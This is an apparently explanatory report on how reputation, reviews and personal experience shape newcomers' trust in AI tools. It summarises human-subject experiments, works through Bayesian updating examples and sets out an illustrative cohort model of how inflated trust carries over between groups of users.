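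It is also unclear how much AI news exaggerates. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary by the same researchers, describes coverage as mostly neutral. The cases above don't contradict this, since they are examples of disputed claims, not a random sample of news. Coverage may also change over time. Nikolova and Angrisani cite Leiter and colleagues (2024), who found that early excitement about ChatGPT gave way to worries about inaccuracy, misinformation and job losses. People who first hear about a system at its launch may therefore get a more favourable impression than those who hear about it a year later.

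A neutrally worded news report can still mislead readers if it repeats a company's exaggerated claim. Most of the disputed claims above came from the companies themselves. Hundreds of mathematicians have warned that the technology industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate what its products can do, according to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an opinion column. This warning is a good reason to check the original evidence, but it doesn't show how often the companies exaggerate.

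An assessor who asks newcomers about scores and rankings can also ask which stories about the system they remember and whether they have heard any corrections. Their answers can show which claims are still circulating.

### Failures that go viral

Viral mistakes can lower trust too far, just as selected successes can raise it too far. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It still gives a thousand wrong answers a day, and users can share the most ridiculous ones. Someone who has seen ten of them online may expect the chatbot to fail often. A less reliable chatbot with a few hundred users might produce no viral mistakes.

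The six steps also apply to reports of a failure. The assessor needs the exact prompt, the version of the system and the number of attempts, and should check whether other people can reproduce the mistake. If the developer has since fixed the mistake, a screenshot of it may keep lowering trust in the system.

Reports of successes and failures may also reach different people. The tax tool is right 70% of the time. Suppose half of its potential users see only praise and expect it to be right 90% of the time, while the other half see only reports of mistakes and expect 50%. The average trust error is zero. But if those who expect 50% decide not to try the tool, a survey of new users will find an average error of +20 points.

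## Testing whether a system's reputation changes newcomers' first trust

Researchers can test whether a system's reputation changes newcomers' first trust by randomly assigning newcomers to groups that read different descriptions of the same system. If the groups then differ in trust by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference. This is a better test than asking newcomers what they have heard about the system, which won't show whether it changed their minds.

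### How the experiment works

The standard version has four steps:

1. Divide newcomers into groups at random. One group reads favourable reviews of the system, another reads unfavourable ones, and a control group reads nothing about it.
2. Before anyone uses the system, ask how many of 100 stated tasks it would get right.
3. Give everyone the same system and the same tasks, and record how they rely on it. One possible measure is control allocation, the choice between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the system, which De Vries and Midden (2008) studied in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*.
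4. Ask for the estimate again after use.

The invented results below are for the tax tool, which is right 70% of the time.

| What the group reads | Average estimate before use | Average estimate after use |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews | 85% | 80% |
| A text on another subject | 75% | 76% |
| Unfavourable reviews | 55% | 72% |

Before use, the two sets of reviews put people's estimates 30 points apart. Compared with the control group, the good reviews add 10 points and the bad reviews take away 20. Without that group, an assessor might conclude that good reviews inflate trust by 30 points. The control group also starts 5 points too high, so some of the inflated trust must have another source, such as people's general view of AI.

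After people use the tool, only 4 of the 10 points that the good reviews added remain. But all three groups still overestimate the tool, so a reputation can lose most of its effect while trust stays inflated.

The control group should read a text about as long as the reviews, so that the groups differ only in what they learn about the system. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) used a recipe for tiramisu. Including a group that reads an accurate description of the system also helps. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, one group was told the automation's true reliability, 75%, and the others were told it was 90% or 60%.

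### Reputation against visible performance

A reputation can stop mattering almost as soon as people start using a system. In *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans' Trust towards an Artificial Agent*, 253 people played a cooperative version of Tetris with a virtual agent. The researchers gave the agent a good or bad reputation, and independently made it play well or badly. According to Becker's *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust*, players could choose one of four pieces themselves or let the agent choose, with no time pressure.

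People who had read that the agent was good reported more trust in it before the game. How often they let it choose during the game and how much they trusted it afterwards depended on its skill, and the researchers detected no effect of its reputation on either. Trust changed most when the agent played better or worse than its reputation.

With about 126 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment would usually have detected an effect of at least a third of a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one. Performance is also unusually easy to judge in Tetris, because a player can see at once whether a piece fits.

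Users of a route planner can't tell from the screen whether a route is the fastest. In an earlier experiment, de Vries and Midden, in *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, asked Dutch students to send imaginary cars across London with four identical-looking planners. The students first learned that either a majority or a minority of other people endorsed the planner. Two planners consistently favoured main roads, and the other two picked randomly from a set of alternative routes. The students didn't know London well enough to judge the routes, but they could bet credits on them. They rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7 before and after using it.

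Before students used the planners, endorsements had a very large effect, about 1.5 standard deviations of the difference between a student's own ratings. After use, the effect fell to about 0.4. (Both figures assume 32 participants, as most of the published statistics imply, although the paper reports 24.) The remaining effect came from the planners that chose at random, and endorsements no longer made a detectable difference for the consistent planners.

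These effects would probably be smaller in real life. Every student saw both popular and unpopular planners, which made the contrast obvious, whereas a newcomer to a real product usually hears one overall opinion of it.

The students also couldn't judge the routes' speed from their consistency, since a planner that always takes main roads may always be slow. They had stopped relying on other people's opinions, but now relied on a pattern they couldn't check either.

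De Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015), in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, found similar results in three further experiments that measured trust in a route planner with both ratings and bets. In one, consistent routes, but not inconsistent ones, overrode the effect of endorsements. In another, people trusted the planner more when its routes looked plausible. A tax tool that always answers in the same orderly way might likewise override the effect of bad reviews, even if many of its answers are wrong. This leaves open whether trust becomes more accurate when nobody reveals the right answers.

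### Introductions to automated driving

An introduction can still affect behaviour when it matters. *The more you know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which 40 people took a simulated 17-minute motorway drive in an automated car. Some had received an introduction meant to raise their trust, and the others had received one meant to lower it. The two groups showed a medium-sized difference in reported trust.

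Drivers given the favourable introduction spent less time looking at the road and more on another task. In the one situation where drivers had to take over to avoid a crash, this group took over 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If there were 20 drivers in each group, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

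However, in two harmless situations, where taking over was optional, the group with the favourable introduction reportedly had 3.65 and 5 times the odds of overruling the car. This is the opposite of what one would expect if they trusted the car more.

The experiment also had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the favourable introduction made some drivers careless or the unfavourable one made the others careful. Drivers had met only one harmless situation before the critical one, so little had happened to contradict what they had been told. Six collisions are still a serious consequence, and a description may do damage in the first ten minutes even if it loses its effect after an hour.

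Kraus, Scholz and colleagues ran two simulator experiments. Trust rose while the car drove without errors, fell after a malfunction and then recovered, but it did not fall in drivers who had learned beforehand why malfunctions occur and how the car responds to them. What people hear in advance can therefore affect how they interpret a failure, as well as how many they expect. Newcomers who have been warned by reviewers about a tool's occasional mistakes may react less strongly to the first one than newcomers who expected none.

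### Beliefs about a chatbot's motives

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested whether the way a mental health chatbot is described changes how trustworthy people find it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they recruited 310 people and told each of them either that the chatbot cared about its users, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive them. About half then talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The conversations lasted about half an hour, and participants then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

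| Description | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: gives effective advice | ELIZA: trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |
| No motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |

The averages and standard deviations published by Pataranutaporn and colleagues show that people who expected a caring GPT-3 chatbot trusted it 0.8 standard deviations more than people who expected a manipulative one, but only about 0.3 more than people given a neutral description. With about 53 people in each group, the smaller difference could be due to chance. The caring description had a clearer effect on ratings of the chatbot's advice, the question closest to reliability, raising them by about 0.4 standard deviations.

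The descriptions made no detectable difference to trust in ELIZA. All three groups rated it near the bottom of the scale and agreed strongly that it often said things that made no sense. Its failures were probably so obvious that no description could have made people trust it more. GPT-3's advice was harder to judge, so the descriptions were more able to affect how much people trusted it.

Participants gave these ratings after using the chatbot, so the ratings measure what remained of the effect, not its initial size. Participants who believed the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect a real difference in the replies. An assessor can separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the replies by having an independent judge score the replies without seeing the descriptions.

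MIT News reports that 88% of people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those who were told it was manipulative. Praise may pass to newcomers more easily than warnings do, at least when the warning is as extreme as calling a mental health chatbot manipulative.

### Brands, test results and reviews

Several experiments gave people information more like what a buyer would see. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people online to an automated driving system. The system came from a car maker with a below-average, average or above-average reputation, and a one-page report described how well the system had done in an imaginary test. Both the maker's reputation and the test result affected trust. People who enjoy thinking things through gave more weight to the test result than others did. Nobody drove the car, so the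 experiment can't show whether either effect would have lasted.

Benchmark scores resemble the accuracy figures in experiments on machine learning models. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy people observed for themselves. Both affected how much people trusted the model and how often they changed their own predictions to match it. The effect of stated accuracy could also change with observed accuracy.

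A stated accuracy figure may have only a small effect on trust. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied how people respond to a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and the confidence it attaches to its predictions. In analyses published alongside the paper, stated accuracy explained about 1.6% of the variation in people's beliefs about the model's accuracy and 3.5% of the variation in the trust they reported. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how often they agreed with the model or switched to its prediction. These percentages depend on how far apart the stated figures were, so a much more exaggerated claim could have a larger effect.

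The evidence on reviews of chatbots is weak. Schneider's master's thesis, *The Role of Social Proof in Electronic Word-of-Mouth (eWOM) on Trust*, showed 326 people many positive or many negative reviews of either an AI chatbot or an app without AI. Those who saw positive reviews trusted the product more and had a stronger intention to adopt it, and the effect was about the same for both products. But participants only reported whether they intended to adopt the product. The thesis also had no neutral text for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the positive reviews added.

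Reading about AI in general may have little effect on trust. Guidi and colleagues asked 280 Italians to read about the history of AI, its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then imagined using an AI system for medicine, insurance or relationships. Neither text about AI detectably changed their trust. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to follow the system's advice was 4.25 after the history, 4.51 after the technical text and 4.30 after the recipe. Even allowing for sampling error, the technical text probably raised willingness by less than half a point.

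However, neither text praised the system that people went on to rate, and participants found the technical one relatively hard to understand. The result is therefore little evidence of how glowing reviews of a particular product affect trust. The system's purpose affected trust more clearly, with people trusting AI most for insurance and least for relationships.

### Hearsay about people

Experiments with human partners suggest that the effect of second-hand information can last longer. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae ran four trust-game studies with 391 participants in total (*Influence of Indirect Information on Interpersonal Trust Despite Direct Information*). In each round, a player either kept a few dollars or passed them to a partner, in which case the sum tripled. The partner then returned half or kept everything. Some partners returned half in 75% of rounds and others in 25%.

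Participants also read a short description of each partner's past behaviour, such as stealing from a tip jar. The descriptions were good, neutral or bad, and were unrelated to how often the partner shared. After every round, participants saw what the partner had done or would have done, so they had plenty of direct evidence. The table shows how often they trusted each partner with their money in the last four rounds.

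| Study | When players read the description | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In every round | 38% | 48% | 53% |
| 2 | Once, before the game | 48% | 52% | 55% |
| 3 | Once, halfway through | 46% | 49% | 60% |
| 4 | Once, before a game with only one partner | 32% | 51% | 58% |

In all four studies, players still trusted partners with a good description more than partners with a bad one. The advantage of good descriptions over neutral ones was less durable, and was clear in the final rounds only in the third study, where players read the description much later.

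The fourth study also measured general impressions, on a scale from 0 to 9. Before the game, a good description raised people's impression of the partner by 1.43 points compared with a neutral description. After 20 rounds the difference was 0.40 points, or 28% of the original effect, and could have been due to chance. A bad description lowered impressions by 4.49 points at first and by 2.29 points at the end, so about half of that effect remained. If the same is true of AI systems' reputations, undeserved praise will fade faster than undeserved criticism.

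### Why the results differ

Length of use doesn't explain why the effect of reputation lasted in the trust game but disappeared in Tetris. Most players in the trust game played 20 rounds with each partner, while reputation stopped mattering at the start of the Tetris game.

The visibility of a system's performance explains more of the pattern. Reputation lost its effect when people could see a skilled or clumsy move in Tetris, or ELIZA's nonsensical replies. It kept some effect when a route planner behaved erratically or a chatbot gave advice that was hard to assess. But players in the trust game saw the result of every round and descriptions still influenced them, so something else must have helped that influence last.

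Part of the answer may be that the descriptions were about character. Someone who steals tips might cheat later even if she has shared so far, whereas few people would suspect a Tetris program of planning to betray them. The chatbot experiment suggests that this isn't only a difference between people and machines, because the descriptions of GPT-3 were also about motives and still affected trust after half an hour. But GPT-3's advice was also hard to judge, so that experiment can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to describe the same machine as dishonest to some people and as error-prone to others, and let only half of each group see its mistakes.

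The contrast is also smaller when trust is measured only as a belief about reliability. Zarolia and colleagues asked players to estimate how often each partner had shared. In the second study, the descriptions no longer affected these estimates in the final rounds, but players still liked the well-described partners more and trusted them with money more often. The descriptions seem to have affected trust mainly through players' general impressions of their partners. A newcomer might likewise learn from experience that the tax tool is right 70% of the time and still rely on it more than she should because she has heard good things about it.

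### How large the first effect is

A reasonable working estimate is that praise raises newcomers' first trust by about a third of a standard deviation compared with a neutral description. If newcomers' estimates of the tax tool have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 6 or 7 points. This estimate is based mainly on the GPT-3 chatbot study, in which people gave their ratings after using the chatbot and the gain in trust could have been due to chance. The effect on trust before use could therefore be larger or close to zero.

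The evidence also differs by source:

- **Other users:** Endorsements clearly affected trust in the route planner, but comparing popular with unpopular planners exaggerates what praise alone would do.
- **Experts and testers:** A reported test result affected trust in automated driving, and stated accuracy had small effects on trust in machine learning models.
- **The maker:** A car brand's reputation affected trust before use. The experiment concerned established brands, so it may not apply to a start-up that few people know.
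- **The press:** None of these experiments gave people real news coverage of a system and then let them use it. The texts about AI in general had no clear effect.

None of the experiments here gave people the same message from different sources, so we can't tell from the results whether newcomers believe a friend more than a tester or a journalist. An assessor could test this by showing every group the same true statement, such as "it answered 70 of 100 tax questions correctly", but naming a different source to each group. The assessor could then tell participants where the statement really came from.

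## Testing whether users' own experience corrects the trust they started with

Experience can correct a newcomer's excessive trust in a system only if she finds out which of its answers were wrong. In the Tetris experiment, players could see every move, and the agent's reputation stopped mattering almost at once. Many of the things people ask of AI systems are harder to judge than moves in Tetris.

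Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge its quality after using it, as with a restaurant meal, and a credence good if they can't judge it even then, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. An AI system can be either, depending on the task.

| Task | How a user could discover an error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a spreadsheet formula | The cell shows an error message | Within seconds |
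| Planning a trip | The museum is closed that day | During the trip |
| Giving career advice | She doesn't get the job, though there may be other reasons | After months, if ever |
| Summarising a long report | She reads the report | Usually never |

A user can often turn a credence good into an experience good by checking it, but checking a summary properly means reading the whole report, which she wanted to avoid.

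The errors that users discover may also be unrepresentative. If the tax tool wrongly allows a deduction, the tax office may reject the claim. But if it wrongly rules one out, the user pays too much tax and probably never finds out, so she could read every letter from the tax office and still undercount the tool's mistakes.

### Conversations with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes per question. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

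In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
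|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who got it. With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one. Without it, they followed the unhelpful assistant slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

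The figures are lower in this experiment because participants had answered the last question correctly and with great confidence, so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer. With feedback, the helpful assistant, which had a perfect record until then, persuaded 67% of people to abandon their right answer, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback protected people from an assistant that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more willing to accept the first mistake of one that had always been right.

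Reliance on the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI adviser in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. This left little room for a good record to increase reliance. In the first experiment, where participants got feedback, the share who gave in to the mixed assistant fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. In the second experiment, where they got no feedback, the share showed no clear trend for any assistant.

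Noticing the assistant's mistakes did little by itself to stop participants from following its advice. During the early conversations of the second experiment, participants resisted the unhelpful assistant more often than the helpful one, and they said afterwards that it had made more mistakes. Yet they followed it just as often in the last conversation. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its final piece of advice. An assessor who measures only what users believe could therefore conclude that experience has solved the problem when people are still acting on wrong answers.

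These assistants were instructed to persuade, and Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for right answers. An assistant that is always wrong is also unusually easy to recognize as unreliable. The tax tool, by contrast, has a 24% chance of getting its first four answers right.

### What people go by when they have no feedback

People who can't tell whether advice is right often judge an adviser by how much it agrees with them. In an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. In three randomised experiments for *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) also found that people use agreement to decide how much to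 rely on a model.

Users who judge a tool by how often it agrees with them can trust it too little or too much. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no tax questions, the user's first answer matched the tool's on 50 questions, and both were wrong on 15 of those. If she took agreement as a sign of accuracy, she would estimate that the tool was right 50% of the time, when it was actually right 70% of the time. But a chatbot that agreed with whatever she already believed would seem almost perfect to her, however many of her beliefs were false.

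People can recognize some bad advice without feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), whose participants estimated the dates of historical events and could judge their advisers fairly well. Someone who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals less about the adviser's knowledge, especially if it comes with a fluent explanation.

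### How quickly trust should fall

Even with perfect feedback, one wrong answer shouldn't change a well-founded belief very much. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much it should. When each outcome is simply right or wrong, one can treat a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of past outcomes, S. After she sees c right answers and f wrong ones,

new belief = (S × starting belief + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

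Suppose a newcomer believes that the tax tool is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it give 18 right answers and two wrong ones. She then asks 20 questions, and the tool gets 14 right and six wrong.

| What she does with the 20 answers | Calculation | New belief | Trust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the truth about all of them | (18 + 14) ÷ 40 | 80% | +10 points |
| Learns the truth about all of them, but gives each half its proper weight | (18 + 7) ÷ 30 | 83% | +13 points |
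| Checks one in ten and ignores the rest | (18 + 1.4) ÷ 22 | 88% | +18 points |
| Notices one error in ten and counts every other answer as right | (18 + 19.4) ÷ 40 | 93.5% | +23.5 points |

In the last row, experience makes her trust more inflated than it was at the start, and more use won't help her.

The other three users would all eventually correct their trust, but at very different speeds. To reduce the error from 20 points to 5, a user who gives full weight to every outcome needs about 60 answers. A user who gives each outcome half weight needs about 120, and one who checks only one answer in ten needs about 600.

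The speed also depends on S. If the newcomer's belief had the weight of only two outcomes, 20 answers with full feedback would bring it to about 72%. A reputation may therefore last longer if people believe it firmly, perhaps because thousands of reviewers seem to agree, than if they heard it in one casual remark.

### How quickly it falls in practice

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared real users with this standard. They asked 240 American adults to do three tasks with a simulated AI assistant, ten times each and in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or left the answer to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

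Before each task, the researchers also asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The replies indicate how much weight the starting belief has. Someone who starts at 90% and expects to drop to about 86% after one mistake has an S of about 20, while someone who expects to drop to 60% has an S of 2.

Over the 7,200 trials, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (47% to 52%, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent replies). Psychologists call this "conservatism". If the newcomer's belief about the tax tool always moved half as far as it should, it would be at 85% after 20 answers with full feedback.

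The average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, the three researchers found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. The rest moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, though that figure excludes cases where participants should have changed their estimates but didn't.

Someone who leaves an estimate unchanged may still have learned something. After one right answer, a user who starts at 90% with an S of 20 should move up by only half a point, and she may not bother to move the slider. But some participants never changed their estimate in all 30 trials, and their estimates ended up 29.5 points from the assistant's true accuracy on average. The others started 30.5 points away and finished 21.1 points away. These gaps include both underestimates and overestimates. Even among the people who responded to feedback,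 ten trials with immediate and complete feedback had removed only about a third of the error.

Longer experience helps correct users' trust, but perhaps not completely. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. The students made 120 or 160 decisions. After each one, they learned the right answer and then judged how likely the adviser was to be right next time. Their judgements moved towards its true reliability but never fully caught up. In most groups, the reliability changed partway through without warning, as it does when a developer updates a product, and this made it harder to learn.

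The students' latest experiences had a particularly large effect on their judgements. A user who reviews an AI system just after it makes a mistake may therefore pass on a lower opinion than she would have the day before.

### Trust that spreads from one task to another

Learning the truth about one task can inflate trust in another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next. A simpler analysis gave 4.3 points, but it adjusted less for people who give high estimates throughout.

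By these figures, a user who has correctly learned that the assistant is right 90% of the time about pictures would start the grammar task with an estimate of its accuracy 9 to 13 points higher than that of a user who thought it was right about pictures 60% of the time. The assistant got only 30% of the grammar questions right. People who had more confidence in the assistant also left more decisions to it, so a misplaced belief could lead directly to over-reliance.

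*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence against this. Someone who has watched a chatbot write working code for months may therefore trust its legal advice more, without ever having checked that advice. An assessor needs to measure whether experience corrects trust on the task that matters, and can't infer this from tasks where errors are easy to see.

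### When visible errors cut trust too far

Research on algorithm aversion suggests people can also overreact to an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, 361 people predicted how successful business students would be. Some began by seeing 15 forecasts from a statistical model, along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus.

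The model outperformed people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

The task may have made the model look worse than an AI tool would. The model predicted each student's percentile, and almost any such forecast is off by at least a little, so participants repeatedly saw it make errors. Someone who asks the tax tool yes-or-no questions sees that it is right most of the time, provided she finds out the correct answers.

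Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if trust in algorithms starts high and drops when people see mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people often credit algorithms with near-perfect performance and that they lose trust in them quickly after errors. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also mentions inflated expectations as a possible cause of aversion.

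Part of what looks like aversion may therefore be correction. A user who lowers her estimate of the tax tool's reliability from 95% to the true 70% has corrected it. Only a fall below 70% is an overreaction. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare users' beliefs with the tool's measured reliability, not just record whether users choose a model or a person.

In a later experiment, people responded much less strongly to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 each time it succeeded. The last column below shows the success rate at which the average bid would break even.

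| Failures in ten attempts | Success rate shown | Average bid | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

The success rate fell by 40 points across the three groups, while the bids fell by the equivalent of only 12 points. If the bids reflect what people believed, participants undervalued the tool in every group but reacted too weakly to the additional errors. The bids also reflect caution about losing money and participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the tool. No group saw a flawless tool, so the experiment can't rule out a sharp loss of trust after the first mistake.

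Asking users to correct a system may also lower their trust in it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to a system. When the task had an objectively correct answer, giving feedback reduced both their trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy, whether or not the system improved. Users who spend months correcting a tool may be slow to notice that it has improved.

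Overreaction to errors matters most if it makes people stop using a system, because they then stop learning about it. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Most chatbot users can edit an answer or ask for another, so they may stay after a mistake that would have made them abandon a forecast they couldn't change. Aversion also depends on people seeing errors, so it won't offset inflated trust in summaries that nobody checks.

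### How to test for correction in a particular system

An assessor can find out whether ordinary use corrects trust in a system by comparing it with use under full feedback.

1. Before newcomers start, ask how many of 100 stated tasks the system would get right. Then ask what their answer would be after one right output and after one wrong one, to estimate how much weight their belief has.
2. Divide them at random into two groups that do the same tasks with the same version of the system. Show one group the correct answer after every output. Leave the other group to find out whatever they normally would.
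3. Ask for the estimate again after 10, 50 and 100 outputs, and compare it with the system's measured reliability.
4. Record how often the second group checks an output. People should work in their usual surroundings, because colleagues can influence how much anyone checks.
5. Near the end, test both groups on known wrong outputs, as with the first users.
6. Keep questioning people who give up on the system, or average trust will rise as they drop out of the survey.

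Suppose both groups start with a belief of 90% about the tax tool and an S of 20. After 100 outputs with full feedback, Bayes' rule would bring them to about 73%. If the group that sees the answers reports 75% and the other reports 91%, people can learn from feedback but can't see the errors in ordinary use. If both groups report about 75%, ordinary use is enough to correct their trust. If both stay near 90%, clear evidence isn't changing their beliefs, and more of it may not help.

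## Working out whether the error grows, levels off or fades

An assessor with an estimate for each link in the chain can combine them to predict how the trust error will change from one cohort to the next. The equation below is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Published models make different assumptions about how people learn from each other, and they help show when the equation is likely to be wrong.

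### A simple chain of cohorts

Suppose one cohort starts with an average trust error of E points. Four numbers determine the next cohort's error:

- **k** is the share of the error that people's own experience removes before they tell others about the system.
- **a** is how much reporting enlarges the error that is left. If a is 1.2, the reports contain 20% more error than the reporters' own beliefs.
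- **s** is the number of points that advertising and other promotion add, whatever the users think.
- **w** is the weight newcomers give to what they hear. The rest, 1 − w, goes to their own expectations, which are right on average in this example.

The first cohort's reports and the promotion together contain an error of a × (1 − k) × E + s, and newcomers adopt a share w of it:

next cohort's starting error = m × E + c

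where m = w × a × (1 − k) and c = w × s

The carry-over factor is m, and c is the new error each cohort picks up from promotion. If w is 0.5, a is 1.2, k is 0.4 and s is 10 points, then m is 0.36 and c is 5. An error of 20 points falls to 12.2, then 9.4, then 8.4. It levels off at c ÷ (1 − m), or about 7.8 points, where the 5 new points replace exactly what each cohort loses.

The table compares this case with four others. The tool is right 70% of the time and a is 1.2 throughout.

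| Case | w | k | s | m | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 | Cohort 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate weight on reports | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.36 | 20 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| The same without promotion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 20 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Heavy weight on reports, some learning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.76 | 20 | 24.1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Heavy weight, little learning | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.03 | 20 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
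| The same without promotion | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.03 | 20 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 27 |

The error stops growing at 27 points because reports can overstate this tool's reliability by at most 30 points, and newcomers who give the reports a weight of 0.9 adopt 27 of those points.

In the third case, the error grows to this ceiling even though m is below 1, because promotion adds 9 points to every cohort. In the last case, m is above 1, but the error takes about a dozen cohorts to reach the ceiling. A sharp rise over two or three cohorts is therefore more likely to come from promotion than from a carry-over factor slightly above 1.

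An assessor with three cohorts can find m by dividing the second change in error by the first. In the first case, the error falls by 7.8 points and then by 2.8, and 2.8 ÷ 7.8 gives 0.36. This works only if w, a, k and s stay the same, and small measurement errors can change the answer a lot. Dividing one cohort's error by the previous one's doesn't give m, because the result includes the error from promotion. In the first case, 12.2 ÷ 20 gives 0.61, which is too high.

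m exceeds 1 only when a × (1 − k) is greater than 1 ÷ w. If newcomers give reports half the weight (w = 0.5), the reports would have to contain more than twice the error that the reporters started with. Experience can make trust more inflated, which makes k negative. For the user who noticed one wrong answer in ten, the error rose from 20 points to 23.5, so k is about −0.18. Even then, with w at 0.5 and a at 1.2, m is only about 0.7. The error can grow through inheritance alone only if newcomers give a lot of weight to other people's reports.

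### How a chain drifts back to people's expectations

Newcomers' own expectations may also be too high. If they are g points too high on average, c increases by (1 − w) × g. Suppose there is no promotion, people report exactly what they believe, and they learn nothing from experience. If w is 0.5 and g is 5, an error of 20 points falls to 12.5, then 8.8, then 6.9, and eventually settles at 5. An error of zero would rise to the same level, so the long-run error depends only on newcomers' expectations and not on what the first users believed.

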